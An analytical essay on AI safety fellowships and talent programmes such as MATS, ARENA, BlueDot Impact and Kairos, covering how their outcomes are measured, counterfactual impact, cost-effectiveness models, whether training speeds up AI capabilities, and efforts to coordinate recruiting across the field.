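In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list, each ranked by at least one stream. Many would probably have done well at another fellowship. Programmes often look for different strengths, and so do mentors within the same programme. At MATS, streams on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those on AI control favoured software engineering and soft skills. These differences can matter a lot, as when MATS rejected yeedrag and Astra then made an offer based partly on the same coding score and references.

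Zurek suggested that applicants who narrowly miss a place at one programme could go straight to the interview stage at another. The South African fellow proposed that programmes write these applicants recommendation letters covering their strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. The second programme would spend less time reviewing people the first had already assessed, and a shared database could save many programmes this time.

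Programmes could give applicants they reject a letter to use when applying to other programmes. This depends on programmes trusting one another's judgement, and applicants often tailor their answers to a particular fellowship, so a good application to one may be no use to another. Letters also take time to write, but even a short one would help the applicant much more than the usual line about how impressive their profile was. Programmes could start with the applicants on their waiting lists, because mentors have already done most of the work of assessing them.

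Most rejected applicants won't have come close to being selected, and they need advice more than a referral. Nearly every fellowship tells them to apply again, and almost half of the letters in one collection recommended BlueDot, which is little help to those who have already taken its courses. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers two standard letters, based on those of 26 organisations, that any programme can copy. Individual feedback would be better, but the templates' author accepts that many organisations lack the time to write it.

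Programmes could at least tell applicants how far they got. They already have this on record, so it would take almost no work. Someone who came 130th out of 2,203 has a good reason to apply again next time, while someone who came 2,000th would probably do better to spend the time on a course or a project first.

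## What the results of training show

A training programme can report what its participants learned, what they produced, where they now work, and what difference the programme made. Funders most need to know what difference it made, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the programme, so most programmes report jobs and papers instead. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed what 17 programmes had published, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and SPAR. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected.

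### Learning and output

Most of the evidence about learning comes from participants' opinions of themselves. People in ARENA's eighth round rated their skills and also their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them. Their average confidence rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 during the course, and in the sixth round it rose from 7.7 to 8.4. Five weeks among enthusiasts would probably raise most people's confidence, whatever they learned. A course can also help people by showing them that the work doesn't suit them, which would count as a failure on this measure. One MATS participant said the program had made them feel out of place in the field, but added that this was "maybe a realization for the better".

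Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four rounds, according to the program's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. Because the ratings measure performance rather than improvement, a fellow who arrived with a doctorate and learned little could easily outscore a beginner who learned a lot.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often, 32 times, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three, which mainly make someone easier to hire, got 75 mentions in total. Better skills add to the work the field can do, but a better CV may only help one applicant beat another to the same job.

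Papers are easier to count, but the counts depend heavily on timing. By spring 2026, 26 of 42 fellows from MATS's sixth round had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of 87 from its ninth. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* notes that the sixth round had had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months. What counts as a publication also varies. In a 2024 survey, 68% of MATS alumni said they had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, an online forum.

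Averages also make it hard to see the fellows who have the most impact. In a discussion of its summer 2023 round, MATS found it plausible that the top one to five participants accounted for most of the impact. If so, a round in which every fellow wrote a competent paper could achieve less than one in which most wrote nothing and one person started an important line of research.

### Where alumni work

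MATS's employment figure is probably the best known in the field. In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. By September 2026, its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gave 75% for MATS alumni. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes the only large data set that covers several fellowships. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal.

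| Group | Date | Result | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four rounds | 2024 | 78% doing alignment research | survey with 72 replies, a 46% response rate |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security | MATS's own figure |
| MATS alumni | September 2026 | 75% in alignment, transparency or security | MATS's own figure |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | by spring 2026 | about 80% in AI safety | LinkedIn profiles and Clay's judgement |
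| The 2022 Cambridge alignment course | 2024 | 36% in AI safety, up from 5% | public profiles of 342 people, plus a survey |
| BlueDot Impact's graduates | late 2026 | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot's own figure |
| Anthropic fellows, past rounds | 2026 | more than 35% joined Anthropic full time | Anthropic's own figure |

Surveys can mislead because people who have left the field are probably less likely to answer. MATS's 72 replies in 2024 came from about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 said they were doing alignment research. The other 85 alumni could all have left the field or all have stayed, so on the replies alone the true share could be anywhere between these extremes:

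lowest possible share = 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

highest possible share = (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely. MATS also looked up where each person worked, a better method because most people's employers are public. Missing replies are a bigger problem for the 2025 survey. If MATS sent it to all of the roughly 446 fellows it then had, only about 28% replied. MATS itself treats the results as an upper bound.

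Clay searched LinkedIn for MATS alumni and found 218, about half the number MATS counted, because the others hadn't mentioned the programme on their profiles. People who leave AI safety have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, although some senior researchers may also remove it to avoid unwanted messages. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and describes the 80% as a rough indication. Several readers were surprised it was so high. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also advises caution, especially about short or remote fellowships, whose participants may be less committed to the field.

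"Working in AI safety" can also mean several things. The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey combines 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said that 80% of its 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but added that some were independent researchers living on grants. A year's grant is a reasonable result for someone with their own project, but it is less secure than a job, and the same funders may be paying for both the training and the work that follows.

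The fall from 80% to 75% is hard to interpret for the same reason. MATS has grown quickly, so many of its 631 alumni finished only recently and may still be looking for work. Some earlier alumni may also have left the field. MATS could settle the question by publishing the share of alumni still in the field one, two and three years after each round.

Programmes that report results on their last day finish counting before most participants have found a job. When ARENA's eighth round ended, six participants were in the middle of hiring processes, not counting another six who had arrived with a job already secured. Two of those hiring processes had come about because the participants were at ARENA's shared office. After the seventh round, ARENA listed 24 people who were applying for full-time technical safety jobs or planned to. These results describe intentions and a few leads, so they can't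 show whether ARENA places people in jobs.

Anthropic says that more than 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full time to work on AI safety, and it has advertised that 25 to 50% of fellows in earlier rounds received an offer. The highest percentages come from small groups. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the first round was for 10 to 15 people, so 40% of them would be only four to six hires. A company that chooses its fellows and watches them for months before hiring the best might also have hired many of the same people through its ordinary process.

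### Repeat fellowships

Of Clay's 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | Alumni found | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
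| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay had chosen fellowships that ought to lead straight to a job, and thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of their alumni went on to another fellowship. The real share is probably higher, because the data include people who were still in a fellowship and couldn't yet have started the next one, and because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

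A reader replied that a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change, and some people need six months for that instead of three. Another compared repeat fellows to undergraduates who do several internships before choosing an employer. Differences between programmes partly support this view. ERA alumni were twice as likely to have done another fellowship after ERA as before it, while MATS alumni were twice as likely to have done one before MATS as after it. Someone who spends a summer at ERA and then gets into MATS is probably making progress, particularly if the second mentor expects more independence.

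Some repeat fellowships are still probably wasteful. One reader wondered how many people return for the money and would be better off with a grant. A fellow who has already written a good paper and takes another fellowship because no employer has a vacancy is using a mentor's time while waiting for a job, and is taking a place from someone who has never had a mentor. Clay's data show only the order of the fellowships, so to tell useful repetition from waste, a programme would have to ask returning fellows what else they had applied for and whether they did more difficult work the second time.

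### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a fellowship costs $3 million and takes 100 people. Two years later, 80 of them work in AI safety, but 55 of those 80 would have done so without the fellowship.

cost per alumnus in the field = $3,000,000 / 80 = $37,500

cost per additional person = $3,000,000 / (80 − 55) = $120,000

Unlike the 80, which the programme can count, the 55 is a guess. Each additional person would cost about $86,000 if the true number were 45, and $200,000 if it were 65. The cost would also be $200,000 if 55 were right but 10 of the 25 additional people had taken jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled.

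The organisers of the 2022 Cambridge alignment course, who later founded BlueDot Impact, made one of the few serious attempts at this guess. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers. They judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for everyone online and sent out a survey, and found 123 working on it roughly full time, an increase of 105.

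Eighty-five of the 105 had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had been planning a different career or had no plan, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,200 for each person working in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20.

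£7,500 is very cheap, but the figure of 20 depends on how the organisers read old application forms. Some of those people might have changed their plans anyway, because ChatGPT came out that November and the field grew quickly over the next two years. The count also leaves out any benefit to the other 85. If the course got each of them into the field six months earlier, it added more than 42 years of work, about as much as 20 additional people would do in two years.

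The organisers could have checked their estimate by looking up the 108 applicants who didn't receive an offer. The course would look much more effective if 15% of them had been working in AI safety by 2024 than if 30% had. The comparison would have been imperfect, since the organisers presumably offered places to the stronger applicants, but it would have taken only a few days.

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% said their publications would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. Those answers are too different to combine, because someone who answered "possibly" may still believe the work would probably have been published anyway. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Eight per cent thought the programme hadn't helped them get through job applications.

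Alumni who like MATS have a reason to answer generously, and none of them can know what they would have done without it. Some described downsides. A former machine-learning engineer said they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure this was a good thing.

Defenders of MATS also argue that, because the pay is modest, anyone with a full-time offer from a good safety organisation would presumably have taken that instead. This suggests that fellows had no such offer when they started, but people good enough to get into MATS might well have had one a year later.

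The strongest claims for training concern the organisations its alumni have founded. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. His explanation is that founders need to know and trust one another, and at MATS they could watch each other work for months without committing to anything. He could be wrong, but his explanation is more specific than most survey answers. According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety organisation that is still active. If even a few of these organisations would not otherwise exist, they could be worth more than all the individual placements, and an estimate of cost per additional person would omit most of their value.

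### Cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models intended to compare very different programmes on one scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers ML Safety Scholars, a student group at a leading university, research stipends for undergraduates, and the Atlas Fellowship, which mainly taught rationality. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers a prize for detecting hidden flaws in trained models, a workshop at NeurIPS, and a social event there. In the tentative results, these professional programmes were more cost-effective than simply paying researchers. The center meant the models only to inform its decisions.

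The common unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which gives a year of work by a better researcher more weight. In its simplest form, such a model multiplies four numbers:

benefit = participants × increase in the chance of becoming a researcher × years of research × quality

Suppose a course with 100 students costs $200,000. If it raises each student's chance of becoming a researcher by 2 percentage points, and each new researcher works for ten years at a quality of 1, the benefit is 20 quality-adjusted years, or 100 for every $1 million. If the increase is 1 point instead of 2, the benefit halves. A 1-point increase would be hard to distinguish from a 2-point one, even with a good survey.

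The weight for quality can matter even more. In the discussion under *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one reader was puzzled that five years of funding came out at 87 quality-adjusted years for a research scientist and 8 for a PhD student. The scientist's figure is more than 17 for each year of work, so most of it must come from the weights. A reply explained that few PhD students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as a PhD student. Citations are a doubtful guide to quality, because scientists have usually been publishing for longer. The center had published its code, which few programmes do, so another reader was able to look through it. That reader found every setting for ability at 1 and asked where the factor of ten entered the calculation.

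An assessment of AI Safety Camp used a simpler method, based on surveys and participants' later careers. It concluded that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher. If each works for ten years, the higher cost gives 333 research years per $1 million, which a commenter found similar to the center's estimate for ML Safety Scholars. Both results depend on guesses about who would have joined anyway and how long they will stay useful, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If AI takes over most research within two years, as many employees of frontier AI companies expect, the AI Safety Camp figure falls to 67 research years per $1 million.

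These models are most useful for comparing programmes under the same assumptions and for seeing which assumption would change a decision. A 30% higher estimate is not a good reason to prefer one programme to another, because a reasonable change to one input could double either estimate.

### Whether training speeds up AI

All these estimates count an additional safety researcher as a benefit. Critics object that the same training supplies frontier AI companies with skilled staff and helps them build dangerous systems sooner.

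Few alumni seem to move into ordinary AI development. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents reported working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS later found two more among late respondents. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. One reader asked which companies and jobs these were, and thought the answer was essential for judging a programme's overall effect. Published figures rarely give this detail. For example, MATS says that more than 200 of its alumni work at a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits.

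Company programmes have also broadened. USC Viterbi lists Anthropic fellowship tracks in machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning, alongside AI safety and security. The first two have uses in safety research, but they are also central to making models cheaper and more capable.

The objection is more serious when it applies to people who stay in safety work, because their research can itself speed up AI. Nathan Labenz, the podcaster who interviewed Kidd, described this as probably the fiercest criticism of the field and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want. It also turned programs that continued a text into assistants millions of people would use, which brought in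 money and talent and sped up the industry. On this view, a fellow who spends a career on a company's safety team may do more to speed up AI than one who works on its data centres.

Kidd didn't dispute the connection. "All safety work is capabilities work", he said, because people use a system more once they can steer it. He was undecided whether this method had done more harm than good, but thought somebody else would soon have invented it. More capable models had also made new safety research possible, including most work on AI control. He thought market forces were too strong for anyone to stop advanced AI from being built, so the field should make safety methods cheap enough that companies will adopt them and governments can require them.

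That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks governments could stop or slow development. A different reply compares the sizes of the two fields. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 people to each. Capabilities staff grow by 5% and safety staff by 50%. If AI progress speeds up in proportion to the number of people working on it, dangerous systems arrive about 5% sooner, but safety researchers still get more done before then:

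1.50 / 1.05 ≈ 1.43, or 43% more

By this reasoning, a programme could send half of its alumni into work that advances AI capabilities and still help, and the real share seems to be far smaller. But the calculation assumes that everyone has an average effect, when one safety researcher whose idea makes AI much more useful could undo the work of hundreds of others. It also assumes that time matters only for research. Governments need time to pass laws and set up inspections, and additional researchers can't make up for the time governments lose.

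What alumni on safety teams work on therefore probably matters more than the 4.5%, and programmes can influence that through the mentors they choose. In a discussion of MATS's 2023–24 winter round, one reader worried that the programme was shifting towards policy too slowly and attracting too many people who wanted to join frontier companies. Kidd said in 2026 that governance had made up about the same share of MATS for two years, roughly a tenth. The panel of 20 to 40 senior people who rate proposed mentors has tended to rate governance researchers lower. He also noted that other fellowships already specialised in policy, and that fellows can do much interpretability research without joining a frontier company, because it needs only models that anyone can download.

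### A better study

Economists can measure the effect of a selective programme by comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed out, since the two groups should be almost alike in everything except admission. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) did this with admission records from all 35 public universities in Texas. Students just above a university's test-score cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than those just below it, and eventually earned 8% more.

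MATS could do something similar with the 63 people on its waiting list from summer 2026. Suppose it compared them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, and two years later 80% of the fellows and 55% of the others worked in AI safety. The standard error of the gap would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/63 + 0.55 × 0.45/63) ≈ 8 percentage points.

A gap of 25 points would be clear, at about three standard errors. A gap of 10 points would not be clear from one round, but if MATS combined three similar rounds, it could detect a difference of about 9 points. It would help that applications predict mentors' later ratings so poorly, because applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are probably very similar.

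MATS has no single cut-off, because each stream ranks its own applicants. Each university in the Texas study also set its own thresholds, and MATS could likewise compare applicants within each stream. A lottery among borderline applicants would give even clearer evidence of the program's effect. Mentors might dislike it, but they already have to choose between people they can hardly tell apart.

Many applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS would join Astra, LASR Labs or another fellowship, so the study would measure how much better MATS is than the next option, not the effect of fellowships as a whole. A funder deciding whether to expand MATS still needs that comparison. A study across several programmes could compare people who got into at least one with similar people who got into none. Neither study would provide much evidence about the few outstanding fellows who may account for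 most of the impact, because they are seldom near the cut-off.

The researchers should decide which jobs count as AI safety before they look at any results, and they should record work on capabilities separately. The people who classify the jobs shouldn't know which applicants were admitted. To measure learning, a programme could also give applicants above and below the admission cutoff the same small research problem before the fellowship and a similar one a year later, and have experts mark the answers with the names removed.

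Clay says several fellowship leaders have told him they strongly want counterfactual figures. They could do the basic study in about 32 hours, less than one fellow's working week, if it took 15 minutes to look up each of the 126 people in the MATS comparison.

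## What a dedicated training and hiring body would do, and who does it now

A study that followed applicants across several fellowships would help every funder and employer, but no one is responsible for organising one. In June 2019 RAISE offered to take on this kind of work for the whole field.

### RAISE's plan to become a consultant

After the Long-Term Future Fund rejected its application, the team talked to one of the fund's grantmakers and concluded that it had been wrong to think it needed a concrete product to be taken seriously. With enough money, it wrote, it would have begun with about six months of study. It would have read research on education and on how science works, asked employers what they looked for, studied existing alignment researchers for patterns, and asked grantmakers how they saw the field. It decided to spend the next year building this expertise and working as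 a management consultant to the field, in which it had found 30 organisations.

RAISE expected to produce six things:

- advice for grantmakers who wanted to pay for training
- advice for students who wanted to learn quickly and test themselves
- ideas for founders who could fill gaps in the field
- essays to move the discussion forward
- reference pages on relevant subjects
- help for research organisations with recruitment

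RAISE believed that effective altruism lacked "a management layer", and that only 80,000 Hours did such work above the level of a single organisation. To fill the gap, it hoped to recruit only one or two people, who would live at the EA Hotel for free with no promise of a salary.

The grantmaker, who had wanted the team to understand the problem before directing others, objected publicly that a consultancy might be even worse than the course. RAISE had already been too quick to tell people what to learn, the grantmaker argued, and now its whole job would be telling people what to do. The grantmaker's warning that failed attempts at coordination make later ones harder came from a longer argument about why coordination work attracts people who can't find technical work to do. According to that argument, these people see that others are badly coordinated and assume they can fix it without special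 knowledge, when coordination requires as much of it as technical work does. The same argument included a suggestion to build something that helps each user immediately, whether or not anyone else uses it.

One commenter doubted that anyone, even people who had thought about it for years, knew what had to happen for AI to go well, and asked whether RAISE was supposed to solve that. The grantmaker mostly wanted the team to think about the question more and to learn from people who had good answers. The criticism was about intention, and whether someone is curious about a problem or trying to look busy with it. The commenter replied that this made the advice risky, because theories about AI risk get no quick feedback from reality and a funder can't easily tell a serious thinker from someone putting on a show. The commenter thought a short, concrete project would be safer.

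Both had a point, but they treated RAISE's six outputs as one job. Helping a nonprofit design a better work test requires an understanding of hiring and the post in question, but telling students to study interpretability rather than AI control requires a view on which will matter more. RAISE wasn't ready to give that view, and it could have avoided much of the objection by starting with recruitment. It said it was working on a revision, but it closed soon afterwards.

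### Who does each part in 2026

Other organisations now do most of what RAISE proposed, though none of them does all of it.

| RAISE's proposal in 2019 | Main providers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advice for grantmakers | Coefficient Giving, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors |
| Advice for students | 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, and student groups with support from Kairos |
| Ideas for founders | Coefficient Giving and several incubators |
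| Essays | MATS, 80,000 Hours and individual writers |
| Reference pages | AISafety.com, and lists that individuals keep |
| Help with recruitment | Kairos and High Impact Professionals |

MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours have each asked employers who they need. Their answers were scattered across forums, newsletters and personal blogs, so Weronika Zurek published a list of them, *Hiring landscape in AI safety* (2026). Each organisation put its own questions to its own contacts, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between two studies reflects a change in the field. The latest high-quality estimate of the field's size that Zurek found was from 2023, so even after collecting all this material, Zurek had either missed McAleese's 2025 count or not trusted it.

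The neighbouring field of responsible technology is more centralised. One organisation, All Tech Is Human, runs a job board, matches candidates with employers and offers data on skills and workforce needs for people who work on the social effects of technology. It covers AI safety along with cybersecurity, public policy and the moderation of online platforms, so an AI safety employer would probably need more specific data.

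Students have more places to go for advice than in 2019, but there are also many more students. Kairos supported 15 student organisers per semester when it began its university programme and now supports more than 100. It also runs SPAR, which received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500. Six months earlier, it had received 2,400. Many applicants said events such as the Hugging Face break-in had prompted their interest. SPAR is one of the programmes most open to beginners, and it therefore rejects thousands of people who have just decided to work on AI safety.

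### Passing candidates from one organisation to another

An employer who wants to hire last year's best fellows usually has to ask around. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026), the director of a field-building organisation describes recruiting for a programme called Frame. The director wanted names from another organisation's applicants, all of whom had agreed to let AI safety organisations see their profiles. Getting the names still took many steps, and the candidates then had to fill in Frame's form, which repeated some of the basic questions.

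One reader recommended High Impact Professionals' talent directory, which organisations can ask to use. Another, from Kairos, recommended Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is building. Fellowships and employers contribute what they know about their applicants and participants, with those people's consent, and anyone hiring or selecting candidates can search all of it. Candidates can see their whole profile, add to it or withdraw. Talent Commons would replace personal referrals, one-off requests and spreadsheets in a dozen formats, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026).

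The saving could be large. If 30 organisations all wanted to exchange records directly, they would need

30 × 29 / 2 = 435 separate arrangements,

compared with 30 if each of them dealt with one database.

Such a database isn't much use until other organisations join, though, and the 2019 warning was about projects of this kind. Kairos is in a much better position than RAISE was, because it can start with the thousands of people who apply to its own programmes. MATS and Constellation have joined an early pilot. Kairos' job advertisement *Generalist (Talent Ops)* also lists as partners GovAI and Horizon, which places technology specialists in American government.

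Kairos is also hiring someone to lead this work full time. According to *Head of Talent Operations*, the job includes running the database, headhunting for other organisations and matching people from Kairos's programmes to posts across the field. Much of this work still depends on individuals. Sam Smith, who took part in a 2026 residency for generalists, holds many calls with candidates, tracks hiring rounds with custom software and introduces people to employers. Grantmakers also do some matching, and Hazell describes headhunting founders as part of a grantmaker's job. A good matchmaker knows things that no database records, such as whether two people would get on, but can only recommend people they have met.

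### Training people to run organisations

Kairos and Constellation describe a bias towards research in AI safety training in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. In April 2026 they announced the Generator Residency as a first step towards correcting it. Residents spend three months in Berkeley and receive a stipend of $6,000 a month, housing and a project budget.

The first 27 residents arrived that summer. Some worked as chiefs of staff, including one who handled recruitment for the founder of a new organisation. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, who usually start without management training, and turned the results into a series of workshops. Two residents prepared an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people interested in policy. Another invited 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend about AI safety, hoping that some would join the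 field.

Residents get faster feedback than researchers do, because a workshop organiser knows within weeks whether anyone came. Learning whether attendees went on to do anything different takes much longer. The projects also need someone to look after them once the residents find jobs. Talent Commons has an organisation behind it, but a workshop series that one resident started could easily lapse.

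The MATS track for founders and field-builders works more like a research fellowship, with mentors who run organisations or programmes themselves. MATS says its winter 2027 mentors include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact and Oliver Habryka, who thought in 2019 that RAISE's team lacked the skills for its project. A student with Alfrink's ambitions could now hear such criticism at the start instead of after two years. Constellation also pairs field-builders with senior advisers through Astra.

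Gen Stream is a London pilot created by early-career generalists who thought Generator was too advanced for most beginners and too far away for people in Europe. Participants have one week to find a gap in the field and make something that fills it.

### Incubators

Constellation's incubator helps founders turn an idea into an organisation by offering office space, operational support and access to experts. Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot Impact also support new AI safety organisations. Zurek pointed out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or raise money, and that they usually get it by doing research. A good organiser with no research record may therefore have to become a researcher first.

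Kairos plans to open its own incubator in early 2027, mainly for non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well. The incubator should help student organisers and former Generator residents, but not union organisers or hospital managers who are new to AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* comes closest to RAISE's idea of suggesting projects to founders. It asks people to start ambitious initiatives on problems "that no one owns". RAISE could only have suggested projects, whereas Coefficient can also fund them.

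Finding suitable founders can be harder than designing a programme for them. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week sprint in San Francisco for people looking for a co-founder. When the organisers learned they had funding, they decided to start within a week, before they had designed anything. They advertised everywhere they could and, after two days, had five sign-ups, three of them spam. Emails to carefully chosen people worked much better and brought in the most capable participants. The sprint filled up with 30 people, and the organisers had to turn away others they would have liked to take. With a searchable list of former fellows who wanted to start something, they could have sent those emails on the first day.

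### Routes for experienced professionals

Successif, High Impact Professionals, Probably Good and Consultants for Impact give career advice to mid-career professionals, and some hold events for them. Zurek thought the field still lacked anything for these people on the scale of student groups, which Kairos supported across the world when it had only three employees. A student can run a group for a year or two and gain relevant experience before any employer takes a risk on them, but a lawyer with children and a mortgage has no similar way to build a record in AI safety while keeping a job.

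Short events are a partial answer. Two Generator residents organised Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026 for people with experience in government, law, finance, cybersecurity and similar fields. It covered all costs and included private conversations with people in the field, advice on grants for changing careers, and support afterwards. Kairos believes short workshops are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to move into it full time, and expected to hold six between June and November, each for about 30 people. It hasn't published a comparison to support this, and someone who takes three days off for such an event may have been close to switching anyway.

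### What is still missing

No one yet keeps candidate records for the whole field. Talent Commons may eventually do so, but it is still a pilot. Programmes also don't collect common outcome data, because each decides which jobs to count and when. Kairos hopes its database could eventually help programmes track their impact. There are no public statistics on policy hiring either, and no project under development seems likely to provide them. Zurek listed other unknowns, including whom foundations other than Coefficient were trying to hire and whether incubators had too few good founders or too many.

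Privacy is one obstacle, because a poor rating from one mentor could hurt a candidate for years, just as a note that they reached the final round at MATS could help them. Candidates can withdraw from Talent Commons, but they will miss opportunities if most employers begin their search there. People who hope to work in government may be especially wary of a record linking them to a movement with politically contested aims. Still, many application forms already include a request for permission to share an applicant's details with other employers, and Zurek thought programmes could make more use of this permission.

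Programmes also compete for the same people. MATS wants employers to know about its fellows, but it has less reason to tell Astra about its best applicants before they have accepted a place. Information about alumni and unsuccessful finalists is therefore the easiest to share, and it is also the most useful for matching because these people are looking for positions. Competition is a bigger problem for sharing data on hiring needs. For example, a policy organisation may not want to disclose that it has been unable to find a director for six months.

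None of these organisations can impose a common standard on the others, even where all of them would benefit from one. RAISE had no authority over its 30 organisations, and Kairos can't make MATS adopt its definition of an AI safety job. A large funder could impose a standard, for example if Coefficient asked every training programme it supports to report where participants were working one and two years later, using the same categories. This would take each programme a few days a year and make their results much easier to compare, but it would also let a funder decide what counts as AI safety.

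### One central body or many specialised ones

A central body would cut a lot of duplicated work. Applicants could enter their education and references once instead of seven times, and new programmes wouldn't have to recruit from scratch. Gaps would also be easier to see. At present, each organisation can reasonably regard policy figures, or training for security specialists, as someone else's responsibility.

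The main danger is that everyone would make the same mistakes. Suppose three programmes each turn down a strong applicant 60% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all three reject the same person is

0.6³ ≈ 22%.

If the second and third programmes rely on the first one's score, the chance is 60%. Out of 200 strong applicants, the field would lose 120 instead of 43. Real programmes fall between these extremes, because they already use similar tests and know one another's referees, but a shared rating would push them towards the larger loss.

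Programmes can reduce this risk by sharing facts about applicants without sharing their own judgements. A shared record could contain an applicant's code, papers, past projects and supervisors' names, but leave out scores and reasons for rejection. Each programme would then have to read the work itself. This takes more time, which is a problem when SPAR gets 6,000 applications, and a reader with ten minutes per application may still look for a famous mentor's name.

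The same danger applies to strategy. After Kairos argued in April that generalists were the biggest shortage, it saw a major shift of effort towards them, including the new track at MATS, Gen Stream and many people moving out of research. Kairos doesn't claim to have caused all of this, and it may well be right about the shortage. But if it is wrong, several programmes will have trained people for jobs that don't exist. Someone in the 2019 discussion had a similar worry that newcomers who work out their view of AI risk together might all arrive at the same answer.

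Kairos is the closest thing the field has to the body RAISE imagined. In 2026 it raised $50 million for two years, or $25 million a year, which is more than 800 times what RAISE asked for in 2018. It also developed in a different order, first running student groups, then taking over SPAR, and only later setting out to coordinate other organisations. By then it had programmes that were useful on their own, as the 2019 critics had recommended.

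Its growth worries some observers. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, had 12 when it announced the grant, and wanted 18 by the end of the year. It was also starting an incubator, a talent operations team and a special projects team, and expanding its workshops. One commenter thought it was taking on too much and probably overestimated how clearly it could define success in each area. Another warned that an organisation growing this fast must be ready to dismiss people later, or its founders will lose the ability to steer it. Applicants can go elsewhere when a specialised programme fails, but trouble at a body that runs the main student programme, the largest part-time fellowship and the shared database would affect the whole pipeline.

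### Dependence on one funder

All $50 million came from Coefficient Giving, and Kairos credits Coefficient with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. So having many training organisations doesn't guarantee many independent views about what to train people for. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main AI safety funders gave to all kinds of safety work in 2025 and how much they expect to give in 2026.

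| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |

Coefficient's share would fall from 74% to 56%. These figures are rough because some include the same money twice and others are extrapolated from half a year. They also leave out two small funds that haven't reported recent totals. Not all the alternatives are fully independent, either. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders, gets some of its initial money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

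Coefficient makes grants and advises other donors. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If Coefficient overlooks a promising kind of training, donors who follow its advice may too. Zurek noted that constraints on Coefficient's public position also keep it from funding whole groups of projects, so some may struggle however well they perform.

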